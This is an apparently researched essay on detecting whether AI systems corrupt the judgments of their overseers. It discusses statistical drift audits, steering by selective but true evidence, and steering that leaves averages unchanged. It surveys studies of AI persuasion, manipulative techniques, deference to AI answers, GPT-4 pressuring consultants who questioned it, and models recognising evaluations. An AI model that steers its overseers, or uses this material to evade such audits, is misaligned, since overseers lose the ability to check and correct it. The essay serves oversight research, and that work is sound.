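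The models' beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and the slope was negative, so the models were overreacting to new data. He et al. had found the opposite, but their models mostly reasoned without receiving new evidence. These models received a few noisy results in a field they already knew something about. An AI overseer that reads a system's arguments also gets new material, but from a source with an interest in the verdict. Neither study shows what such an overseer's normal score would be. The auditor could measure this by giving the frozen copy neutral material on similar plans.

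Akke and colleagues also found that measurement error makes a rational reasoner appear to overreact. Suppose an overseer's real belief is 50%, but the auditor measures it as 60%. The next measurement will probably be lower even if the belief hasn't changed. High readings therefore tend to fall and low ones to rise, which lowers the slope and adds movement. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the slope was −0.035 and the excess movement 0.024 per step. After a correction, neither differed significantly from zero. Because this kind of error lowers the slope, it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

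Akke and colleagues correct the slope using the reading before the current one, because its error is unrelated to the errors in the latest change. This requires three readings, so an auditor with only one from before exposure and one from after can't do it. It is therefore worth questioning overseers at least twice before they start working with the AI.

### When a persuader selects the evidence

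Suppose there are ten findings about every plan, five for it and five against. Each favourable finding doubles the odds that the plan is sound, and each unfavourable one halves them. Someone who sees all ten ends up with the belief they started with. The AI shows the overseer only four findings, all favourable and all true, so a fact-checker finds no errors.

An overseer who ignores this selection doubles the odds four times. Odds of 1 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the belief rises from 50% to about 94%. The same thing happens with every plan:

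| Belief before | Belief after | Change in points | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | +60 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 94% | +44 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 98% | +18 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The average change of 41 points makes the steering obvious. The other tests are less helpful. The slope across these three starting points is about −0.7, which looks like overreaction to evidence. It doesn't reveal that all the movement is towards approval. Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal for the plans that start at 50%, so an auditor who applied the movement test only to those plans would find nothing wrong.

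If the overseer knew that the AI could find four favourable findings for any plan, seeing them would provide no information, and the overseer's belief would not change. Real overseers probably make some allowance for the AI's selection of findings, but not enough. If each finding multiplied the odds by only 1.2, a belief of 50% would still rise to about 67%. The average change in belief over many plans measures how far overseers fail to allow for this selection.

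### Honest corrections are predictable too

An overseer's beliefs will also move in a predictable direction when the AI corrects a bias the overseer started with. Suppose an overseer thinks plans of a certain type succeed 70% of the time, but only 50% of them do. The AI presents the full record, and the overseer's average belief falls by 20 points. Anyone who had already seen the record could have predicted the fall, but the overseer couldn't, so the overseer's reasoning may have been rational throughout. Augenblick and Rabin likewise point out that when people reason correctly from a wrong starting belief, their beliefs move on average towards the right one.

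Correcting overconfidence changes the slope instead. If an overseer learns to say 80% rather than 90%, and 20% rather than 10%, the average change is zero but the slope is −0.25. An auditor could easily mistake this improvement for overreaction.

On checkable plans, the auditor can see whether the average belief has moved closer to the actual success rate. It moves closer when the AI presents the full record. When the AI presents the four selected findings, the average belief moves from 50% to 94% even if only half of the plans are sound. On plans that nobody can check, the auditor can't tell from the same movement alone whether the AI is steering the overseer now or the overseer was wrong before.

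### Steering that leaves the average alone

The judge in the prosecutor example passes all of these tests because she updates correctly on the evidence, even though the prosecutor chose that evidence to get convictions. Her belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50% in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the rest, so her average belief stays at 30%. The average movement in her belief is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to an average of 0.15.

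The auditor has to include the acquittals to get this result. Among flagged defendants alone, the judge's belief always rises from 30% to 50%, which would look like a clear violation. An auditor of research plans could make the same mistake by examining only the plans the AI chose to discuss.

Steering can also leave the average unchanged when the overseer isn't reasoning well. Suppose an overseer starts at 50% on each of 100 plans. After exposure, the overseer is 90% confident in the 50 plans that benefit the AI and 10% confident in the other 50, although both groups are equally sound. The average change is zero, and movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.16. Only information about which plans are sound, or who benefits from them, would reveal the problem.

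*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) draws a distinction that explains this gap. It studies AI agents that learn what to aim for while already acting, for instance by asking people. A learning process is "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change the expected result. It is "uninfluenceable" if the result depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

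In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent it asks recommends. Each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of becoming a banker is 50%, so the process is unriggable, and the child's expectations satisfy the martingale property. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the choice of parent determines the career. If the parents always agreed, asking would only reveal what they both thought, and the process would be uninfluenceable.

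The difference can have large effects. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose side depends on a coin toss. Normally it is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can switch the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it switches, there is a 50% chance that the rule will reward a white win, so this process is unriggable too. The agent will still switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

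Tests based on the martingale property check for changes in the expected result, so they can detect rigging but may miss other kinds of influence. To rule out all influence, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the agent's goal to what would have happened without it. For example, an agent told to follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead follow the instructions that person would have written had nobody turned the agent on.

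A simple simulation of the parents example tested this idea, treating the mother's answer as correct. An ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It calculated an expected reward of 5.2 but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent that followed what the mother would have said earned 5.0.

The unexposed reference overseer plays a similar role in a drift audit. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so developers would have to set the rules carefully in advance. Relying entirely on unexposed judgments would also prevent overseers from using anything true they learned from the AI.

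## Is it corruption if independent reflection would reach the same conclusion?

Suppose an overseer believes no research plan should go ahead with more than a 1% risk of a harmful release. After two weeks of working with the AI, the overseer accepts risks of up to 2%. Reference overseers who reflected on the question using neutral materials also settle on 2%. The convergence signature is absent, and if their reflection was sound, the change doesn't count as corruption under the definition used here.

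Whether the definition gives the right answer depends on how reflection works and on what the AI did. Reflection may have only one possible result, in which case the AI just got the overseer there sooner. It may have several acceptable results, and the AI may have chosen among them. Or the 2% limit may be right, but the overseer may hold it for bad reasons or have become worse at judging the next question. The overseer's verdict would match the result of independent reflection in all of these cases, so a match can't show which one occurred.

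### Getting to the only answer sooner

If sound reflection on the limit always leads to 2%, the AI has saved the overseer time, much as a good teacher would. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that many fields define a person's interests as what the person would want after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. On that view, the AI has served the overseer well, and an auditor who objected would be penalising the AI for helping.

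But people also care about how they change their minds. Franklin and colleagues call these concerns "preference-change preferences" and argue that a good result doesn't always justify how someone brought it about. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By this standard, if the AI got the overseer to accept 2% by repeating itself until they gave in, it manipulated them even if 2% is correct.

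Another objection is that an AI that hurries an overseer to a conclusion can take away some of the control that reflection, as Christiano and Dai describe it, gives people over their own path. Christiano pointed out that idealised people can choose their own experiences, and Dai added that, unlike real people, they don't have to face strange new inputs before they are ready. In the same exchange, Shah gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, tried it himself, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens would presumably have reached the same conclusion if someone had waterboarded him against his will, but that would still have been harmful, and far more so than hurrying an overseer.

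A drift audit can't settle these objections because they concern the conversation, not the verdict, so the auditor would have to read what the AI said. But the auditor can test whether the AI is only speeding up the overseers' own reflection. If so, the AI should have much more difficulty leading similar overseers to the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) suggests a related criterion in *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on whether a person's values are what an idealised version of that person would value. By this criterion, it counts against a way of persuading people if it would have worked whatever its content.

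By that criterion, the conversations about conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues studied look suspicious. GPT-4o without most of its safeguards moved belief about as far when it argued for a theory as when it argued against, so it can't have been leading people to the only conclusion sound reflection could reach in both cases. But Carlsmith doesn't think the criterion is enough. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that illegitimate. Some ideas might also take hold because of their content, so a persuader couldn't swap in a different message, and the criterion wouldn't catch them.

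### When reflection could end in several places

Philosophers often describe careful moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. This doesn't settle how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition. Scientists can choose the balance that most often leads to the truth, but Carlsmith points out that this isn't possible if the right values are simply whatever the process produces. Two people could then start with the same views, read the same books in a different order, and end up with different values, with no further fact about which of them went wrong.

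One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would make them an egoist too, and that they would then regard the book as a revelation, though beforehand they might regard it as brainwashing. Whether their idealised self is an egoist depends on whether idealisation includes reading the book. Christiano's point doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone who can choose their own experiences still has to decide whether to read it.

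If reflection could lead the overseer to either 1% or 2%, an AI that steers the overseer toward one of them arguably does no harm. Both limits are acceptable by the overseer's own standards, and something has to settle the choice. Without the AI, it might have depended on a talkative colleague or the order of two reports. Carlsmith imagines people whose choice of how to reflect depends on the weather or what they had for breakfast.

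But chance influences such as breakfast push some overseers towards 1% and others towards 2%, so their effects roughly cancel over many questions. An AI that benefits from approvals can push the same way every time. Each verdict may then be one that the overseer could have reached alone, even though hardly anyone would have reached the whole set. Similarly, in the example from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, either career was acceptable, but the child's choice of which parent to ask could determine the result.

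Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying forever to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions. At some point, often now, they have to create themselves. If so, information can't settle which acceptable result of reflection an overseer should choose, and an AI that makes that choice takes it away from the overseer.

Asking the overseer afterwards won't settle the question, because someone who now accepts 2% will probably approve of whatever persuaded them. Carlsmith argues more generally that a process, even brainwashing, can easily win the approval of the person it produces.

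### What happens to philosophers' judgments

Whether the conclusion people reach by reflecting depends on the path they take is partly an empirical question. Moral philosophers are useful to study because they reflect on hard cases for a living. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, nearly all experiments on irrelevant influences on judgment until the early 2010s had used people without philosophical training, so defenders of expert judgment could say that the results didn't apply to philosophers.

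In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which people judged moral cases. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment by the same researchers, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. The experiment used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch case, a person diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, a person shoves a hiker into its path, and in the Drop case, a person pulls a lever that drops someone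 into its path. Each participant judged the Switch case and one of the other two, in random order.

They then said whether they accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would make the Push and Drop cases worse than the Switch case. The first three rows of the table cover everyone in the 2015 experiment, and the last two cover only philosophers.

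| | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Switch case (1 = extremely good, 7 = extremely bad) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated the Push and Switch cases the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated the Drop and Switch cases the same | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers endorsing the doctrine, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers endorsing the doctrine, 2015 | 59% | 62% |

The effect on particular cases replicated clearly. People judged the Switch case more harshly if they had just considered pushing or dropping someone, and were more likely to rate the two cases the same. Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else, including those who said they were experts on these very problems and those who said they already had a stable opinion.

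The effect on the doctrine did not replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original without knowing the earlier research, which is too few for a fair comparison. An auditor therefore has good evidence that order affects verdicts, but only mixed evidence that it affects the principles people draw from them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first trolley case rose from 49 to 98 seconds, but the order effects were no smaller. In a choice between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, 79% of philosophers chose the risky one when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options described how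 many would be saved. Reflection didn't reduce this effect of wording either.

A minute and a half is little time to reflect. Reflecting reference overseers would have days, and could compare the cases side by side or reread them in another order. The experiments show that expertise and brief reflection don't remove the effects of order and wording, but a week of thought might. Until someone tests this, an auditor shouldn't assume that reflecting overseers who agree have found the only possible answer. If they all read the materials in the same order, they may agree because of that order. Agreement among people who read them in different orders would be better evidence.

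### Counting favourable answers

When an AI chooses between acceptable results, an auditor can't detect its influence from a single verdict and has to look at many. Suppose reflecting overseers split evenly on each of 20 questions, and an overseer exposed to the AI then answers all of them. If exposure has no effect, each answer has an even chance of being the one the AI favours, so about 10 should match the AI's preference.

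| Answers the AI favours, out of 20 | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 12 | 25.2% |
| 13 | 13.2% |
| 14 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 0.6% |

With a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, an AI fails if it gets its favoured answer 15 or more times. The test is weak with so few questions. An AI that raises the chance of its favoured answer from 50% to 70% on every question would still pass 58% of the time. With 100 questions, the threshold would be 59 favoured answers, and the same AI would pass less than 1% of the time.

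Evenly split questions are hard to identify, though. If 65% of all overseers would say yes to a question after reflection, a panel of ten would still split five to five about 15% of the time. The auditor might then blame the AI for a tendency the overseers already had. An even split also doesn't prove that both answers are acceptable. The question might have a right answer that the panel didn't have time to find, and the AI's argument might reveal it.

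The calculation assumes that the 20 answers are independent, but often they won't be. Suppose all 20 questions depend on whether the overseer accepts the 1% limit or the 2% limit. Half of all unexposed overseers would choose 2% and therefore give the favoured answer to all 20 questions. The test would then effectively have only one question, so the auditor would need to compare many overseers to learn anything.

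Above all, the test works only if the auditor knows which answers the AI favours. If it favours approving ten plans and rejecting ten others, it can secure all twenty decisions while the overseer's approval rate stays at 50%. As with the types of error, the auditor has to write down the favoured answers beforehand, for example by marking those that would give the system more access or less supervision.

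A system may have a goal nobody thought of, which would make the list of possible goals wrong. Even if the list is right and the AI fails the test, its arguments may have been good ones that happened to serve its goal. A fail justifies a closer look at the arguments, preferably by people who have no contact with the system.

### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Suppose two overseers both reject the ten plans that reflecting overseers would reject, so convergence is perfect for both. The first understands that these plans use a control that misses contamination, while the second rejects whatever the AI marks as risky. If the AI stops marking such plans, the first will still reject the next ten with the same flaw, but the second will approve them.

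The second overseer has arguably suffered no harm so far. An approval process exists to produce correct verdicts, and these were correct. People constantly rely on doctors, engineers and accountants whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce. If the AI's warnings have been accurate, trusting them may even be rational.

Trusting the AI is a problem because the overseer's job is to check it. A patient who trusts a doctor can get a second opinion, but the overseer is supposed to provide the second opinion on the AI. Bad reasons can also do damage later, even if the overseer doesn't depend on the AI. An overseer who rejects a plan because the AI has wrongly convinced them that the laboratory that proposed it is careless will go on to reject that laboratory's good plans.

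Franklin and colleagues describe the philosopher Ben Colburn's objection that unconscious ways of changing people's preferences interfere with autonomy. People who didn't notice the process can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. An overseer in that position may hold the right view and still be unable to tell when the reasons for it no longer apply.

The definition of corruption can cover much of this if the auditor applies it to the overseer's other judgments, such as "I can rely on the AI's warnings" and "this laboratory is careless", as well as the verdict on each plan. The overseer might reject both of those judgments on reflection. An auditor could therefore ask overseers for their reasons along with their verdicts, and compare both with those of overseers who have reflected independently.

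However, people may adopt reasons to fit verdicts they have already reached. In the 2015 experiment, 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after judging the Push case, and 50% did after judging the Drop case. The doctrine treats the two cases alike, since both use a death as a means. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that physical contact made the Push case feel worse, and that people then used the doctrine to explain the feeling. The difference among philosophers, 63% versus 57%, was not statistically significant.

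An overseer in this position could sincerely cite a respectable principle even though something else produced the verdict, so it is safer for the auditor to change the plan and see whether the verdict changes too. An overseer who rejected a plan because of its cheap control should accept it with the expensive one, even if the AI says nothing.

### Why more verdicts don't settle the question

An auditor might hope to avoid these arguments by collecting enough verdicts to work out what the overseer really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this can't work without further assumptions. They write a person's behaviour as

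p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, which represents what the person wants, and p is the planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The result, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation.

Even someone who knew all of π, how a person would act in every situation, couldn't work back to a single R, the goals behind those actions. The person may want only to do exactly what they do and be perfectly good at it, want the exact opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it, or want nothing and simply act this way. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation can be, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated. They also prove that any sensible-looking pair of goals and biases has a counterpart of about the same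 complexity with the opposite goals.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to an AI that can override what someone wants. The AI either leaves a person alone or makes them act as if they had a different goal. Three explanations fit the resulting behaviour equally well. Applied to the overseer who now accepts a 2% risk, the first would be that the overseer reasons well both before and after exposure and really wants something different after it. The second would be that exposure bypassed the overseer's reasoning, but the new verdicts happen to serve what the overseer really wants after exposure. The third would be that the overseer wants what they always wanted, and exposure made them act against it.

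All three predict the same verdicts, so testing more plans wouldn't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer a measure of overriding called regret, which is the value the person could have achieved minus the value their behaviour actually achieves, both according to R. Suppose that by the 1% standard, the best possible verdicts on a set of plans are worth 100 points and the overseer's new verdicts are worth 60, so the regret is 40. By the 2% standard, the new verdicts may be perfect and the regret zero. The auditor has to decide which standard is the overseer's own before using regret to tell whether exposure overrode it.

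The measure also has no neutral starting point, because even an AI that could have corrected an overseer's mistakes but left them alone counts as overriding the overseer's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination, which many people would consider most important here.

They leave open the possibility that we can know what someone wants. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. The convergence signature depends on an assumption of this kind, that what reflecting overseers conclude is a good guide to what the exposed overseer really wants. More data can't prove it, but people can argue about whether it is reasonable for a particular panel and question.

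Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he will. She makes the same move for opposite goals. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose.

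This may give auditors an advantage with AI overseers, whose internal workings they can inspect. They could check, for example, whether the overseer's verdict on a plan depends on the evidence in it or on who recommended it. But they would have to know what the parts of the system represent. Alice's code is easy to read only because Armstrong and Mindermann gave the variables helpful names.

### Which version of the overseer should decide?

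If the overseer's standard was 1% before exposure and is 2% now, someone has to decide which version of the overseer has the authority to judge the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ (the Greek letter theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI tries to maximise the total

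Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)

where R_θ is how a person in state θ would rate an action a that takes the world from s to s′. The AI's actions can also change θ, so its designers have to decide which θ should do the rating.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first time, Bob hates it and rates it −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later time +100. If each time is scored by the rating Bob gives it then, an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will do best by converting him.

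In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike the life. If only his original preferences count, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every moment of it at −10. So counting only a person's original preferences doesn't stop an AI from changing them.

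Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each:

| Standard | Whose rating counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Favours any influence the person ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views or, as with Derek, still change the person |
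| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
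| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Requires someone to choose, and can still move the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Under ParetoUD, one of the two standards that Carroll and colleagues propose, an AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Among the options that meet this condition, the AI must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, the original Bob and the conspiracy theorist disagree so completely that the AI must do nothing.

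A drift audit faces much the same choice. Asking overseers whether they approve of how they have changed resembles final reward. A snapshot resembles initial reward, an unexposed reference overseer resembles natural shifts reward, and a reflecting one resembles privileged reward. The match isn't exact, because the rewards are goals for an AI to maximise, while an audit only measures the AI's effects. But the rewards' flaws carry over if developers use the audit's results to train or select systems. For instance, a system that does well by the snapshot may do so by keeping its overseers from learning anything.

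These simple examples show how each standard can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI's designers already know how each version of a person would rate everything and can say what would have happened without the AI. Their model has no direct way to represent a person's opinion about the change itself, such as "I don't mind becoming more lenient, but I don't want flattery to be the cause". Franklin and colleagues consider such preferences essential, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding them could help describe legitimate influence.

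Carroll and colleagues found that if they kept all the numbers in Bob's example and changed only the story, the same influence could seem desirable. An auditor who had only the ratings from before and after couldn't tell the two stories apart. Bob's conversion is objectionable because of what people already believe about conspiracy theories.

Despite these results, Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to treat someone who changes. An auditor could borrow the idea behind ParetoUD and accept a new standard without further review only if the snapshot, the reflecting overseers and the exposed overseer all approve of it. That would let through some improvements, such as a better way of measuring the risk of a release, but it would hold up the move from 1% to 2%, because an overseer who believes in a 1% limit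 will object to 2%. If the overseer is an AI, the auditor could show the frozen copy the arguments that changed the exposed overseer's mind, but then the copy would have been exposed too.

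## How close are present AI systems to being able to do this?

An AI system that deliberately corrupted its overseers while leaving the learning pattern behind would need four abilities. It would have to be persuasive enough to change their judgments and know roughly what the audit measures. It would also have to predict what overseers would conclude without it, and teach them the same standard across hundreds of conversations. Unplanned evasion requires less:

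| Ability | Why deliberate evasion needs it | Does unplanned evasion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive strength | To change the overseer's judgments at all | Yes |
| A model of the audit | To produce the learning pattern on undiscussed and checkable plans | No, training or selection can produce the pattern |
| A prediction of unaided conclusions | To avoid the convergence signature | No, but any match is then down to luck or selection |
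| Consistency | To teach one standard that carries over to other plans | Yes, but copies of one system share their habits |

Research from 2025 and 2026 provides strong evidence that current systems are persuasive enough, but much less evidence about the other three abilities.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Current AI systems can persuade people more effectively than very good human persuaders, at least in text and with strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table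 shows how many points the humans moved people, relative to a non-political chat, and how many more points the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
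| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. An overseer who switched from rejecting something to approving it would be making the same kind of change.

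The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing false claims, and whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Overseers who spend their days reading long AI-written reports face the same kind of volume that seems to have given the AI its lead.

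In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did, so its influence extended to a real decision, though one with little money at stake.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A sceptic can reasonably say that a 1.9-point shift falls far short of corrupting the standards people judge by.

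However, persuasion that fades can still be enough if the overseer approves a plan on the day of the conversation. Fading also makes the influence harder to detect. Suppose approval rates start at 50% and shift by as many percentage points as these opinions did. An auditor who compared exposed and unexposed overseers immediately would need about 230 verdicts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten months later, the auditor would need nearly 11,000 from each group.

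Overseers also talk with the AI repeatedly. If the effect faded at a steady rate over ten months, half of it would be gone after about three and a half months, by which time an overseer who used the AI weekly would have had 15 more sessions. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. For overseers, that question matters more than the size of the effect after one chat.

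Overseers may also be harder to persuade than these participants. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The researchers also didn't tell participants whether they were talking with a human or an AI, whereas overseers know they are dealing with an AI, and it is their job to be suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but reading a label is much less demanding than checking the AI's work.

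### Do manipulative conversations look manipulative?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, suggests that reading conversations for manipulative language would be a poor way for auditors to find corruption.

Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with some participants, and told it not to deceive anyone when talking with others. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers then measured whether people's beliefs changed and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

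Another language model checked the replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading AI was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four outcomes, but neither did significantly better than the other, even though one used manipulative techniques more than three times as often.

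When the AI appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it was promoting. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned a group of people. These correlations are exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. The AI may also have appealed to fear and guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

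In the other two areas, the instruction to manipulate did sometimes help, strengthening more people's existing beliefs about investments and reversing more people's preferences about supplements. But the researchers counted the techniques only in policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether the techniques caused the difference.

Counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for measuring the overseer's judgments, because a conversation may change the overseer's mind without any such phrases, or contain many and have little effect.

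Some of the study's results support sceptics. The AI had the least influence on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. How persuasive an AI is depends on the topic and the audience, and none of these conversations involved professional reviewers judging research plans.

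### When people are trying to check the AI

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes doesn't necessarily help people find them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and finally researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

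After doing research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have treated any detail they could confirm as support for the whole answer. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who received $15 for each correct answer, although it rose less than confidence in correct ones.

Participants ended up 73% accurate when they also received GPT-4's research suggestions and 74% accurate when they didn't. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI help averaged 73%. An auditor who compared only these averages would find no sign of the AI's influence on accuracy.

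Individual scores varied much more among the ten people without AI, though, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 among the others. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than 98% of them. One explanation is that people who saw GPT-4's answers mostly deferred to them, so their scores clustered near its own score of 75%. If so, they would also have made many of GPT-4's mistakes. Overseers could lose their independence in this way without becoming less accurate on average, and an auditor could look for this by checking whether their mistakes match the AI's.

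Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, since their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Recchia and colleagues also did not assign them at random. GPT-4 is an old model, and it was only explaining its answers. But this means people deferred to it even without a deliberate attempt to persuade them.

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a field study described by Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, followed 72 consultants from Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 gave them more statistics in support. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. After further questions, it combined claims about its own credibility with logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

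Walsh reports how GPT-4 argued but not how many consultants gave in, so this is evidence that an AI can pressure the people who check its work, but it doesn't show how well the pressure works. In research on sycophancy, by contrast, models abandon correct answers when someone challenges them. Models may well do both, depending on their training and how the person objects, so an overseer can't conclude much from whether an AI stands by its answer.

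People sometimes resist AI persuasion. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that an AI agent tried and failed to persuade a real software maintainer during a test in July 2026.

### Knowing what the audit measures

A system has to suspect that a drift audit exists before it can plan around it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. The benchmark uses transcripts from ordinary use and from evaluations described in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. It measures how reliably each model recognises evaluations and how easily models can recognise each evaluation.

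This ability, known as evaluation awareness, is less useful against a drift audit than against an ordinary test. An AI taking an ordinary test may notice that the questions look artificial, but in a drift audit the overseer answers the questions, perhaps weeks after working with the AI and without it present. The conversations that influenced the overseer were normal work, so they contained no test for the AI to recognise. The AI would have to learn about the audit another way, such as from a remark by the overseer or published descriptions of similar audits.

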